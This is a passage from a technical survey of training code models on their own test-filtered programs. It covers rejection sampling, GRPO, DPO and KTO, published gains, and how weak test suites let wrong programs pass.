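*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes both methods with one formula, in which each sampled output's gradient has a coefficient. In rejection sampling the coefficient is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. The same paper introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that also uses negative coefficients. GRPO samples a group of $G$ outputs for a problem and gives output $i$ the coefficient, or advantage,

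$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 2 of 8 programs pass, $\mu = 0.25$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each pass gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$.

Negative advantages directly lower the probability of failed programs. Under rejection sampling, failed programs lose probability only because probabilities must sum to 1. Raising the probability of the sampled programs that passed leaves less for all other programs, including any correct ones that weren't sampled.

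*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives an exact formula for the GRPO update without clipping or the penalty for drifting from a reference model. Suppose the model samples $G$ programs for a problem, a fraction $\mu$ of them pass, and their 0/1 rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\bar{s}_+$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ over the passing programs and $\bar{s}_-$ the average over the failing ones. The GRPO update for that problem is $\sigma(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$. The first step of rejection sampling, averaged over all $G$ samples, is $\mu \bar{s}_+$.

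| Passes out of 8 | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | $0.125\,\bar{s}_+$ | $0.33\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$ |
| 2 | $0.25\,\bar{s}_+$ | $0.43\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$ |
| 4 | $0.5\,\bar{s}_+$ | $0.5\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$ |
| 7 | $0.875\,\bar{s}_+$ | $0.33\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$ |
| 8 | $\bar{s}_+$ | 0 |

Rejection sampling gives a problem more weight the easier it is for the model, unless the weight is capped. GRPO gives the most weight to problems whose verdicts are evenly split between pass and fail, and none to problems whose verdicts all agree. If a model always solves a problem, $\bar{s}_+$ averages to zero over many groups, so the rejection-sampling step in the last row mostly reinforces whichever programs happened to be sampled.

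GRPO therefore has a built-in pass band, which removes groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be removed this way for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems with recorded solve rates. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more problems to replace them.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested how much the two ends of the band matter, again on maths. They started from a plain policy gradient with rewards of +1 and −1, which lowers the probability of every sample on a problem with no correct answers. Dropping those problems gave the largest improvement. Dropping fully solved problems did little on its own, and so did dividing by the standard deviation. Rejection sampling automatically excludes problems with no correct answers. But Xiong and colleagues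 also found that training only on correct samples made the model's outputs lose variety faster than GRPO did.

### Restarting from the base model or continuing

ReST-EM restarts from the base model each round, so only the training data carries over. ReST instead continues from the latest fine-tuned model. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches using a PaLM 2 model. Both gave similar results on APPS, the source of the training problems, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, which was held out of training.

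Restarting each round from the base model is meant to limit how far the model drifts from it. If training continues from the last model instead, changes that suit only the training problems can build up over the rounds. A restart discards those changes, but each round then has to relearn everything from its own training set. Restarting also doesn't restore lost variety in the solutions, since the new samples come from the previous round's model. Ni and colleagues reduce the risk of losing variety by storing accepted solutions throughout training, so a solution stays available after the model stops producing it.

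### Learning from failed programs

Selection discards nearly every sample on hard problems, although many failed programs are partly right. Ni and colleagues keep the part of a failed program that matches a known solution. Suppose the problem is to find how many pencils remain after someone buys 3 boxes of 12 and gives away 5. The first program below is the reference solution, and the second is a failed sample.

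```python
# Reference solution
boxes = 3
per_box = 12
total = boxes * per_box
left = total - 5

# Failed sample
a = 12
b = 3
c = a * b
d = c + 5
```

After three lines, the variables in both programs hold the values 3, 12 and 36. The method ignores variable names, so it counts the first three lines of the sample as partly correct and saves them. The model trains on this prefix without an end-of-program marker. Later sampling can also start from the prefix, which makes a complete solution easier to find.

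Compared with training on one reference solution per problem, the full method raised a 2.7-billion-parameter model's pass@100 on the GSM8K maths problems from 35.5% to 44.5%, but did not improve pass@1. Most of the gain came from complete solutions, and in one comparison the partial ones added 3 points. The matching step needs at least one known solution, and a single extra variable is enough to prevent a match. Ni and colleagues tested only straight-line programs but suggest that a loop or branch could count as a single step.

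*ReST-RL* also restarts from prefixes, but takes them from the highest-scoring program for each problem and favours short prefixes. It treats the prefix only as part of the prompt and uses reinforcement learning to train the model on new continuations.

Another approach is to repair the failed program. In work on natural-language feedback, Chen and colleagues sampled 30 programs for each MBPP task from CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters. For 321 of the 974 tasks, none passed. Annotators picked a failed program that looked easy to fix, explained what was wrong and wrote a corrected version. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on 44 such examples to repair a program given an explanation. This copy produced passing repairs for 61% of 128 other tasks that the original model had never solved. They then fine-tuned the original model on 78 of these repairs, one for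 each solved task.

Pass@1 on 100 test tasks rose from 26% to 36%. Fine-tuning on MBPP's own reference solutions for the same training tasks gave 22%. The researchers suggest that the repairs were easier to learn from because they were closer to what the model would write itself. The method can produce training examples for problems where none of the model's own programs pass, but it needs human annotation, which averaged $23 and 27 minutes per example. When a GPT-3.5 model wrote both the explanations and the repairs, pass@1 was 19% or 25%, depending on the prompt, no better than the 26% before training.

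An easier way to help the model is to put the correct answer in the prompt and ask for a solution that leads to it, as *STaR* does for questions the model fails to solve. Singh and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and got many more solutions that reached the correct answer through wrong reasoning.

Failed programs can also serve as examples of what to avoid. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), each training example is a pair of programs for the same problem, here a passing one $y^+$ and a failing one $y^-$. The loss is

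$$-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model and $\beta$ is a constant. Training widens the gap between the two programs relative to the starting model. The loss depends only on that gap, so the passing program can itself become less likely if the failing one drops further. DPO also imposes a pass band, because a problem needs at least one pass and one failure to form a pair. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses individual programs labelled good or bad, so the numbers of passes and failures need not match.

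In *PLUM*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024) compared these methods with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on six instruction-tuned models. They typically sampled 20 programs per question and removed code that did not run, since using it as negative examples brought no consistent benefit. Rejection sampling and KTO used the same passing programs. Averaged over HumanEval, MBPP and their extended versions, KTO outscored rejection sampling on all six models, by 0.7 to 7.7 points. Rejection sampling left four of the models below their starting scores. GPT-4 wrote the tests, so all the trained models benefited indirectly from a stronger model.

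*DSTC* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds pairs of good and bad examples when the model has written both the programs and the tests. It uses the program that passes the most tests as the good example and picks the bad one from programs that fail an easy test. This makes the pair less dependent on any single test being right.

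## What models gain, and how much the test filter contributes

Models usually write more correct programs after training on their own passing ones, but the test filter accounts for only part of the gain. Fine-tuning also gives the model practice with the task and its format, and in distillation, where the programs come from another model, that model's knowledge contributes too. Measuring the filter's share requires a comparison with a second model trained on unfiltered programs from the same source.

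### Gains over the starting model

In their puzzle experiments, Haluptzok and colleagues started from a weak model, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, which had a pass@100 of 7.5% on 228 held-out puzzles. After two rounds of training on its own puzzles and checked solutions, it reached 20.6%. Most of the gain came from the first round, though it used only 25,000 puzzle-solution pairs and the second used a million. The researchers stopped after two rounds because further rounds would have taken substantial resources and the second had added little. Fine-tuning the same model on 635 correct Codex solutions to human-written puzzles raised the score only to 10.5%, presumably because that set was so small.

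Singh and colleagues ran ReST-EM on the 2,342 introductory training problems of APPS. Accuracy on the test problems rose by 5.6 points for the smaller of two PaLM 2 models and 6.4 for the larger. Again, most of the gain came in the first round. When test scores fell in the second round, scores on the training problems were still rising, which is consistent with overfitting.

The larger model also gained slightly more on MATH, 6.3 points against 5.9, whereas earlier work on school mathematics had found smaller gains for larger models. These differences could be due to chance. In another experiment, training on 4,000 MATH questions gave a slightly lower score than training on 2,000, which Singh and colleagues attributed to variation between training runs. Repeating the runs to measure that variation would have cost too much.

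They also sorted the MATH problems by how often the base model solved them. Accuracy rose at every level of difficulty, and rose most on problems the base model had solved 25% to 75% of the time.

Rejection sampling also works when the model can revise its program. In *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 70B up to three attempts at each problem in CodeContests, a set of contest problems built for AlphaCode. After a failed attempt, they showed the model which public tests had failed and prompted it to reason about the problem before trying again. They drew 200 such dialogues for each of 13,213 training problems. About 60% of the dialogues ended in a program that passed every test, and these covered 7,238 problems. They kept only these dialogues, removed the reasoning prompts and near-duplicate programs,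 limited each problem to 50 solutions, and fine-tuned the model on the rest.

Under the pass $n$@$k$ metric, the model writes $k$ programs per problem, but only $n$ are submitted, chosen by their results on the public tests. With three programs and one submission, training raised the score on CodeContests test problems from 24.1% to 29.7%. The original model reached 27.7% when given the reasoning prompts at test time. Prompting alone therefore gave most of the gain, and training added two points beyond that.

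Most of these experiments use self-contained problems, but *REPOST* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used 7,415 functions from 824 GitHub repositories. A language model moved each function into a separate script with the code it depends on. The tests, also written by a language model, check whether a new version of the function behaves like the original. Fine-tuning StarCoder2-7B on the original functions raised its HumanEval score from 34.8% to 37.2%, and adding the model's own passing programs to the same training set raised it to 39.6%. The gains were smaller on 296 held-out repository functions, where the starting model solved 78, the model trained on the originals solved 82, and the model trained on both solved 84.

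*SelfCodeAlign* (Wei, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest gain on a standard coding benchmark. A model invented coding tasks based on concepts from real functions, wrote several responses to each task along with tests, and was then fine-tuned on one passing response per task. Training on 74,000 of these examples raised CodeQwen1.5-7B's score from 45.7% to 67.1% on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with about 80 times as many tests. However, CodeQwen1.5-7B was a base model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so any reasonable set of tasks and responses might have improved its score considerably.

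| Study | Model | Test problems and metric | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haluptzok and colleagues | GPT-Neo 2.7B | Puzzles, pass@100 | 13.1 |
| Singh and colleagues | PaLM 2, smaller and larger | APPS, introductory | 5.6 and 6.4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | CodeContests, 1@3 | 5.6 |
| Xie and colleagues | StarCoder2-7B | HumanEval, pass@1 | 4.9 |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HumanEval, pass@1 | 5.5 |
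| Wei and colleagues | CodeQwen1.5-7B | HumanEval+, pass@1 | 21.4 |

### Training with and without the filter

Haluptzok and colleagues used Codex to generate two sets of a million puzzle-solution pairs, one with only verified solutions and one with unchecked solutions. GPT-Neo 2.7B reached 38.2% after training on the verified set and 21.5% after training on the unchecked one. The original model scored 7.5%, so the unchecked data added 14.0 points and verification added another 16.7.

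Verification removed wrong solutions, but it also removed every puzzle that Codex failed to solve, so the remaining puzzles were shorter on average. The 16.7 points therefore measure the combined effect of better solutions and a different set of puzzles.

The same model also improved, to 15.4%, when trained on verified data from a 125-million-parameter model in the same family. Haluptzok and colleagues credit the interpreter's filtering, since such a small model contains little knowledge to transfer. That is plausible, but they did not train on unverified data from the small model, so training on puzzles, even without filtering, could explain some of the improvement.

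Wei and colleagues ran a closer comparison on ordinary programming tasks. They built three training sets of 15,600 examples each: one with only passing responses, one with only failing responses, and one with random responses, of which 24% passed. Training on passing responses gave 65.2% on HumanEval+, compared with 61.6% for random responses and 57.9% for failing ones. A larger random set of 27,700 examples also gave 61.6%, still below the smaller passing set.

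| Training data | GPT-Neo 2.7B on puzzles, pass@100 | CodeQwen1.5-7B on HumanEval+, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.5% | 45.7% |
| Failing programs only | | 57.9% |
| Unfiltered programs | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| Passing programs only | 38.2% | 65.2% |
| Filter's share of the total gain | 54% | 18% |

HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so these percentages correspond to 75 solved by the base model, 95 after training on failures, 101 after random responses and 107 after passes. This order is what one would expect if models learn more from correct code, but only six problems separate each trained model from the next. Training on failing programs still added 20 problems to the base model's score. Those programs showed the model what an answer to a coding request looks like, and much of their code may be sound. Some may also have been correct programs that failed faulty tests, because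 the model wrote the tests too.

Equal numbers of examples do not guarantee equal tasks, either, because the passing set leaves out every task with no passing response.

The filter may have contributed more in the puzzle experiment because a puzzle's check is exact, whereas self-written tests are sometimes wrong. But the two experiments also used different models, metrics and sources of data, so the 54% and 18% are only roughly comparable.

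### When failing programs taught more

Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning*, got the opposite result with distillation. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote solutions to contest problems, writing a long chain of thought before each one. The researchers ran the solutions to CodeContests problems against up to 50 tests per problem and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on three versions of the data. They tested the resulting models on CodeContests and on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems.

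| Training set | Examples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Passing solutions | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
| Failing solutions | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

On LiveCodeBench, training on failing solutions scored 5.3 points higher than training on the same number of passing ones, a difference of about 15 of the 279 problems. On CodeContests, the two scored almost the same. The evidence that filtering failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that failing solutions are better training data.

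Ahmad and colleagues found that the failing solutions came from harder problems. This follows from sorting samples by verdict. If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the trainer draws the same number of samples for each problem, the problem's expected shares of the passing and failing sets are

$$w_i^{\text{pass}} = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad w_i^{\text{fail}} = \frac{1-p_i}{\sum_j (1-p_j)}.$$

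If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and each is sampled 100 times, the passing set has 90 solutions to the easy problem and 10 to the hard one. The failing set has 10 attempts at the easy problem and 90 at the hard one. Problems that the model never solves appear only in the failing set. Comparing passes with failures therefore also compares easy problems with hard ones. Elsewhere, Ahmad and colleagues saw some of their largest gains when they added more varied and difficult problems, which supports this explanation.

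The chains of thought offer another explanation. A solution can fail because of one wrong index after thousands of tokens of useful analysis, and the student model trains on that analysis too. The teacher was also much stronger than the student, so even its failed attempts may have contained methods the student did not know. A model's own failures are less likely to contain methods that are new to it. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, where the model learned from its own mostly short responses, training on failures gave the worst results.

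Some of the rejected solutions may also have been correct. Ahmad and colleagues describe the failing set as solutions that "fail all tests". If they meant that each solution failed every one of its tests, one wrong expected output would not be enough to reject a correct solution. Something would have to affect every test for the problem, such as an unexpected input format. Problems with such faults would be most common among those with no passing solutions. The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports this pattern in repository tasks, where unclear instructions or mismatched tests were much more common among tasks that a model never solved than among those it solved often.

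A matched experiment could separate these explanations. For every problem with both passing and failing solutions, the trainer would put equal numbers of similar length into a passing set and a failing set. Both sets would then have the same mix of problems. If the advantage of failing solutions disappeared, problem difficulty would be the likely cause. If it remained, the trainer could repeat the comparison without the chains of thought, and then again after removing failed programs that pass corrected tests. Repeating all of this with the student's own samples would show whether the stronger teacher mattered.

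Matching leaves out problems with no passing solution, which may be the most valuable. Testing their value would require two more training sets of equal size, one with only passing solutions and one with some of those solutions replaced by failed attempts at unsolved problems.

### Fewer good examples or more unfiltered ones

Once the samples have been generated, a model can be trained on all of them or only on those that pass the tests. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, training on 15,600 passing examples gave a score 3.6 points higher than training on 27,700 unfiltered ones. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, training on 151,251 passing examples gave a LiveCodeBench score 7.1 points lower than training on 445,618 unfiltered ones. Filtering in that experiment removed two thirds of the data, including most of the difficult material, and any benefit from greater correctness was too small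 to offset the loss.

*The Verification Horizon* reports an experiment in which an AI agent, instead of tests, filtered the training data. The tasks were long software projects with open-ended specifications, which a fixed test suite cannot cover. The agent inspected each finished codebase and assessed it against the specification over several rounds. Training on the examples it selected consistently beat training on a random sample of the same size.

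Comparing filtered and unfiltered training sets of equal size shows whether the selected examples are better, but it doesn't account for the samples discarded to get them. This comparison is the relevant one if samples are easy to generate and the training budget is the limit. If the supply of samples is the limit, training on the selected examples has to beat training on the entire unfiltered pool, as it did for Wei and colleagues.

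### The model's own programs or someone else's

A model's own programs are often at least as useful for training as programs written by people or by other models. Singh and colleagues compared human and model solutions as training data on about 5,000 MATH questions, with one solution per question from each source, and the model-written solutions gave better results. They suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own output. This may also be why CodeGen-Mono learned more from repaired programs than from reference solutions.

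A stronger model's programs have the advantage of covering more problems. Singh and colleagues found that the small PaLM 2 did better when trained on the large PaLM 2's MATH solutions than when trained on its own solutions, probably because the large model had solved more of the training questions.

For repository functions, Xie and colleagues compared training a model on its own programs with training it on programs from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In both cases they also asked for repairs of failed programs and added those that passed. Training on the stronger models' programs gave scores 0 to 0.8 points higher across two trained models and three benchmarks. The stronger models also solved more functions than StarCoder2 did (3,606 against 1,573), so this small advantage may come from having more examples.

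Wei and colleagues tested several combinations of source and student by running their whole pipeline with five models. The scores are on HumanEval+.

| Model trained | Before training | Own data | Data from the next stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 35.4% | 34.1% (Llama-3-8B) |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.3% | 42.7% | 40.2% (StarCoder2-15B) |
| StarCoder2-15B | 37.8% | 55.5% | 53.0% (DeepSeek-Coder-33B) |
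| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 44.5% | 65.9% | 62.2% (CodeQwen1.5-7B) |

Models scored higher with their own data in all four comparisons, though by only two to six problems each. Wei and colleagues conclude that a model benefits more from its own data unless the other model is clearly stronger. StarCoder2-3B fits this rule, since it reached 42.1% when trained on data from DeepSeek-Coder-33B. Llama-3-8B fits it less well, since it scored 41.5% with data from the same, much stronger model and 42.7% with its own.

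Training on CodeQwen1.5-7B's filtered responses gave a score of 67.1%, compared with 65.9% for training on unfiltered GPT-4o responses to the same tasks. The difference is two problems, and only one set was filtered, so the result is weak evidence about which model's programs are better to learn from.

### Comparison with reinforcement learning

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the same model. The task is to fix a reported issue in a software repository by reading files, running commands and editing code. The researchers trained the model on 230 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues with tests, and tested it on the other 270. However, they had already studied the model's behaviour on all 500 when they designed the method.

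The fine-tuning data came from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct. The project used one underlying model throughout, so the main experiment appears to have trained that model on its own output. The method filtered examples less strictly than ordinary rejection sampling. It weighted each of the 5,061 examples, giving the most weight to repairs that passed the benchmark's tests and that the search had selected or the model's own verification had scored highly. Other repairs received less weight and could be included based on the model's verification alone, so some incorrect repairs remained in the data.

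The reinforcement learning stage used GRPO. Its full reward covered both the repair and the quality of the tests the model wrote, while a simpler version rewarded only correct repairs.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 46.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 35.2% | 51.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, full reward | 35.9% | |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning for correctness only | 39.6% | 56.7% |
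| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, full reward | 43.0% | 60.7% |

Used alone, the two methods were about equal on pass@1, at 95 and 97 of the 270 issues, but together they did much better. Reinforcement learning with the full reward added 4.0 points to the original model and 7.8 points to the fine-tuned one. It may have helped the fine-tuned model more because that model produced good repairs more often, which gave it more successes to reinforce.

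The version that rewards only correctness is the closest to ordinary reinforcement learning from test results. It added 4.4 points to the fine-tuned model, while fine-tuning had added 3.3 to the original. But it started from the improved model and drew new samples from it, so the larger gain could come from those samples as much as from the use of failed attempts. A fair test would compare it with another round of rejection sampling that starts from the same model and draws the same number of new samples.

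Smaller models gained more from fine-tuning than from the reinforcement learning that followed. For a model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning raised pass@8 from 21.9% to 30.4%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 33.3%. For one with 14 billion, pass@8 rose from 27.0% to 36.7% and then to 42.6%. If these models were fine-tuned on the larger model's repairs, their gain from fine-tuning came from distillation.

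### Whether the gain lasts with many samples

Training can raise pass@1 and still lower pass@k. Suppose a model solves one problem with probability 0.3 per sample and another with probability 0.01, and that training changes these to 0.6 and 0.001. Average pass@1 nearly doubles, from 15.5% to 30%. With 300 samples, the model almost certainly solves the first problem both before and after training, but its chance of solving the second falls from 95% to 26%. Average pass@300 therefore drops from about 98% to 63%.

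Selection can make rare solutions rarer, which could lower pass@k, but in the published experiments on code pass@k mostly rises. Singh and colleagues found that the larger PaLM 2 model did better after training at every value of $k$ they tested, usually with the largest improvement at $k = 1$. In Mohsin and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning raised pass@8 by 4.4 points and pass@1 by 3.3. Their weighting favoured varied attempts, and the average number of different places in the code that the model tried to fix over eight attempts rose from 1.41 to 1.98.

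Zheng and colleagues also tested with larger numbers of samples. On CodeContests, with 300 programs and 100 submissions per problem, the score rose from 56.2% to 61.1%. They also ran the trained model on TACO, a collection of contest problems sorted by difficulty, after removing overlapping problems from the training data.

| TACO problems | 3 programs, 1 submission | 300 programs, 100 submissions |
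|---|---|---|
| Easy | 31.6% → 34.1% | 60.2% → 58.9% |
| Medium | 14.2% → 18.0% | 44.6% → 45.3% |
| Medium-hard | 9.5% → 13.0% | 36.2% → 39.4% |
| Hard | 4.4% → 8.1% | 20.6% → 23.3% |
| Very hard | 1.8% → 3.5% | 9.0% → 12.0% |

Performance dropped only on the easy problems, by 1.3 points, which is fewer than three problems out of 200. The trained model also changed its program more between attempts, which may have helped it on difficult problems where small corrections can't fix a bad approach.

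The number of rounds may explain why these results seem to conflict with the loss of variety in the GiFT experiments. Zheng and colleagues varied the prompts, removed near-duplicate samples, and trained only once. Repeated rounds without such measures could still lower pass@k. There could also be a drop that appears only beyond 300 samples, since a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts has little effect on any of these scores.

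### Transfer to other tasks

Gains carry over to similar problems, but less reliably to different ones. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on APPS, its HumanEval score also improved, but further rounds lowered that score too. Training on APPS caused no major losses on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks, and brought slight gains when the model reasoned step by step.

The Llama model that Zheng and colleagues trained on CodeContests improved on other contest problems but hardly changed on simpler ones. Its pass@1 went from 71.8% to 72.1% on HumanEval+ and from 34.2% to 35.1% on LiveCodeBench. Pass@10 stayed level on both.

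Wei and colleagues reported a 21-point gain on HumanEval+, but the same model gained less on other benchmarks. It gained 6.7 points on data science tasks, 5.0 on MBPP+, 4.0 on writing whole classes, 1.6 on LiveCodeBench and 0.6 on editing existing code. HumanEval+ tests writing short functions from a description, which resembles many of the tasks in the model's training data.

Part of an agent's gain can come from using its tools correctly. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repository issues, the model fine-tuned by Mohsin and colleagues solved 15.7% of issues, up from 2.3% before training. The share of runs with a formatting error or an overfull context fell from 39% to 26%. In a control on SWE-bench Verified, training aimed only at correct use of the interface raised pass@1 from 31.9% to 32.6%, about a fifth of the gain from the full fine-tuning. Mohsin and colleagues did not report a similar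 control for SWE-bench Pro, where the original model had more trouble with the interface. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 still harder tasks, the model solved none before or after training, but the number of tasks on which it passed at least one required test rose from 17 to 21.

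## What a pass or a fail reveals about a program

An incorrect program can pass and a correct one can fail, so how much a result reveals about a program depends on the tests and on the mix of programs the model writes.

### A few inputs leave most behaviour open

In task 11, Program B deletes every occurrence of the given character, which gives a wrong result only when the character occurs at least three times. None of the original three tests has such an input, so adding more tests like them would not expose the error. The shortest input that exposes it is the string "aaa" with the character "a", for which Program A correctly returns "a" and Program B returns an empty string.

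Random tests would probably miss the mistake too. If each test uses a string of five random lowercase letters and a random letter to remove, only about one input in 1,900 contains that letter three or more times, and B would pass a suite of 100 such tests 95% of the time. If the strings instead contain only the letters a and b, and the letter to remove is always "a", half the inputs expose B, and it would pass three random tests only one time in eight.

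*Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) measures how much the choice of test inputs affects fault detection, using suites of three tests on 180 tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Suites picked for high detection caught 92% of a separate set of faulty programs, random suites caught 91%, and suites picked for low detection caught 62%. Nearly all the faulty programs were correct solutions with a small artificial change. These errors may be easier to catch than a model's own misreading of a task.

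Larger suites have the same limitation. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying all $2^{54}$ possible pairs of inputs, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". Rejection sampling treats every program as a black box, which Dijkstra proposed to avoid by reasoning from the program's structure.

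A less demanding standard is that the test results contain enough information to infer what the program does on other inputs. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) traces this idea to the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker in the 1980s. The tests for task 11 don't meet this standard, because "remove the first and last occurrence" and "remove every occurrence" both fit the results.

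### How likely a passing program is to be correct

A pass is still evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. For one problem, let $p$ be the share of the model's samples that are correct, $\tau$ the share of correct programs that pass, and $f$ the false positive rate. Out of all samples, a share $\tau p$ is correct and passes, and a share $f(1-p)$ is wrong and passes. The precision is therefore

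$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a suite passes every correct program and 5% of wrong ones.

| Samples that are correct | Samples that pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.5% | 99% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 69% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 17% |
| 0% | 5.0% | 0% |

The same test suite passes almost all correct programs on an easy problem and mostly wrong ones on a hard problem. A pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by $\tau/f$, here 20. If half the samples are correct, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 20 to 1. If 1% are correct, they rise from 1 to 99 to 20 to 99. To reach 95% precision in the second case, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.05%.

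A pass is therefore weakest as evidence of correctness on the problems the model finds hardest. If the model cannot solve a problem at all, and each wrong program has a 5% chance of passing, at least one of 64 samples passes with probability $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or 96%, and every program that passes is wrong. This fits AlphaCode's results, where most problems with passing programs still went unsolved.

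A false positive rate of 5% is a realistic average, but the rate varies between problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports a mean of 8.3% on a sample of 300 problems, with 81 of them above 5%. Adding tests cut the mean to 2.1%.

The false positive rate also depends on which wrong programs the model writes. Austin and colleagues' best model made B's mistake in every sample for task 11, so its false positive rate there was 100%. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) points out that a weak suite accepts the same wrong program every time it appears. Unlike random errors in the verdicts, these errors do not average out over many samples.

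Stronger models tend to have higher false positive rates. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on HumanEval, using the original tests as the filter and the larger HumanEval+ test suites to decide which programs were correct. The average false positive rate, meaning the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests, rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. One plausible reason is that a strong model's mistakes more often affect only unusual inputs.

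Precision can still be higher for the stronger model because it writes fewer wrong programs. With these two false positive rates, a weak model that gets 10% of its samples right would have a precision of 88%, and a strong one that gets 90% right would have 97%.

Precision is also high when the candidates start out nearly correct. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), models repaired buggy programs, and only four of the 216 repairs that passed the tests but differed from the reference solution were wrong. This figure does not apply to ordinary sampling, because a model writing a program from scratch can go wrong in many more ways.

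### Why more sampling finds more false positives

For a single problem, drawing more samples produces more wrong programs that pass but leaves precision unchanged. Across a problem set, extra samples also yield passing programs for problems that had none before. These tend to be the hardest problems, where precision is lowest.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the consequences for a system that samples until a program passes and then submits it. Iyengar later gave an exact formula for one problem. If a sample passes with probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$, the chance of submitting a correct program within $N$ attempts is

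$$\frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right).$$

The bracket approaches 1 as $N$ grows, so the success rate approaches the precision. In the example where 1% of samples are correct, the success rate can never exceed 17%, even though a large enough set of samples almost certainly contains a correct program. The tests cannot distinguish that program from the wrong ones that also pass.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, using the original tests to accept programs and the extended suites to judge them. They drew at least 200 samples per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. Weaker models had lower ceilings, and several of them could not match GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy even with unlimited sampling.

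They also found that programs that pass on later attempts are wrong more often than those that pass on early ones, and explained this with a simple model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, Llama solves 58% of tasks with probability 0.87 per sample and the other 42% with probability 0.13, and the tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. Easy tasks usually get a pass on the first attempt, so later attempts are mostly on hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

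| Attempt that gives the first pass | Share of these tasks that are hard | Share of passing programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 16% |
| 2 | 65% | 42% |
| 3 | 93% | 58% |
| Many | nearly 100% | 63% |

Extra attempts can do more harm than good if wrong programs have serious consequences. When the penalty for a wrong submission was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models tested, even with no penalty for computation.

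Rejection-sampling fine-tuning usually draws a fixed number of samples instead of stopping at the first pass, so these limits do not apply to it directly. The training set can still get worse with more samples if the trainer caps the number of programs per problem. For example, if 50% of samples are correct on one problem and 1% on another, and the tests for both pass 5% of incorrect programs, about 13% of the passing programs are wrong at any sample size without a cap. With a cap of 10 per problem, the wrong share is about 26% at 64 samples and 44% at 640, because the easy problem has reached its cap while the hard one keeps adding programs.

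Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, observed a similar pattern in mathematics, where they used accepted answers for preference training (DPO). They grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected answer, then had human experts recheck accepted answers. The experts judged 28% of these wrong when two attempts were enough, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Language-model judges found far fewer errors, at most 24% in the hardest group.

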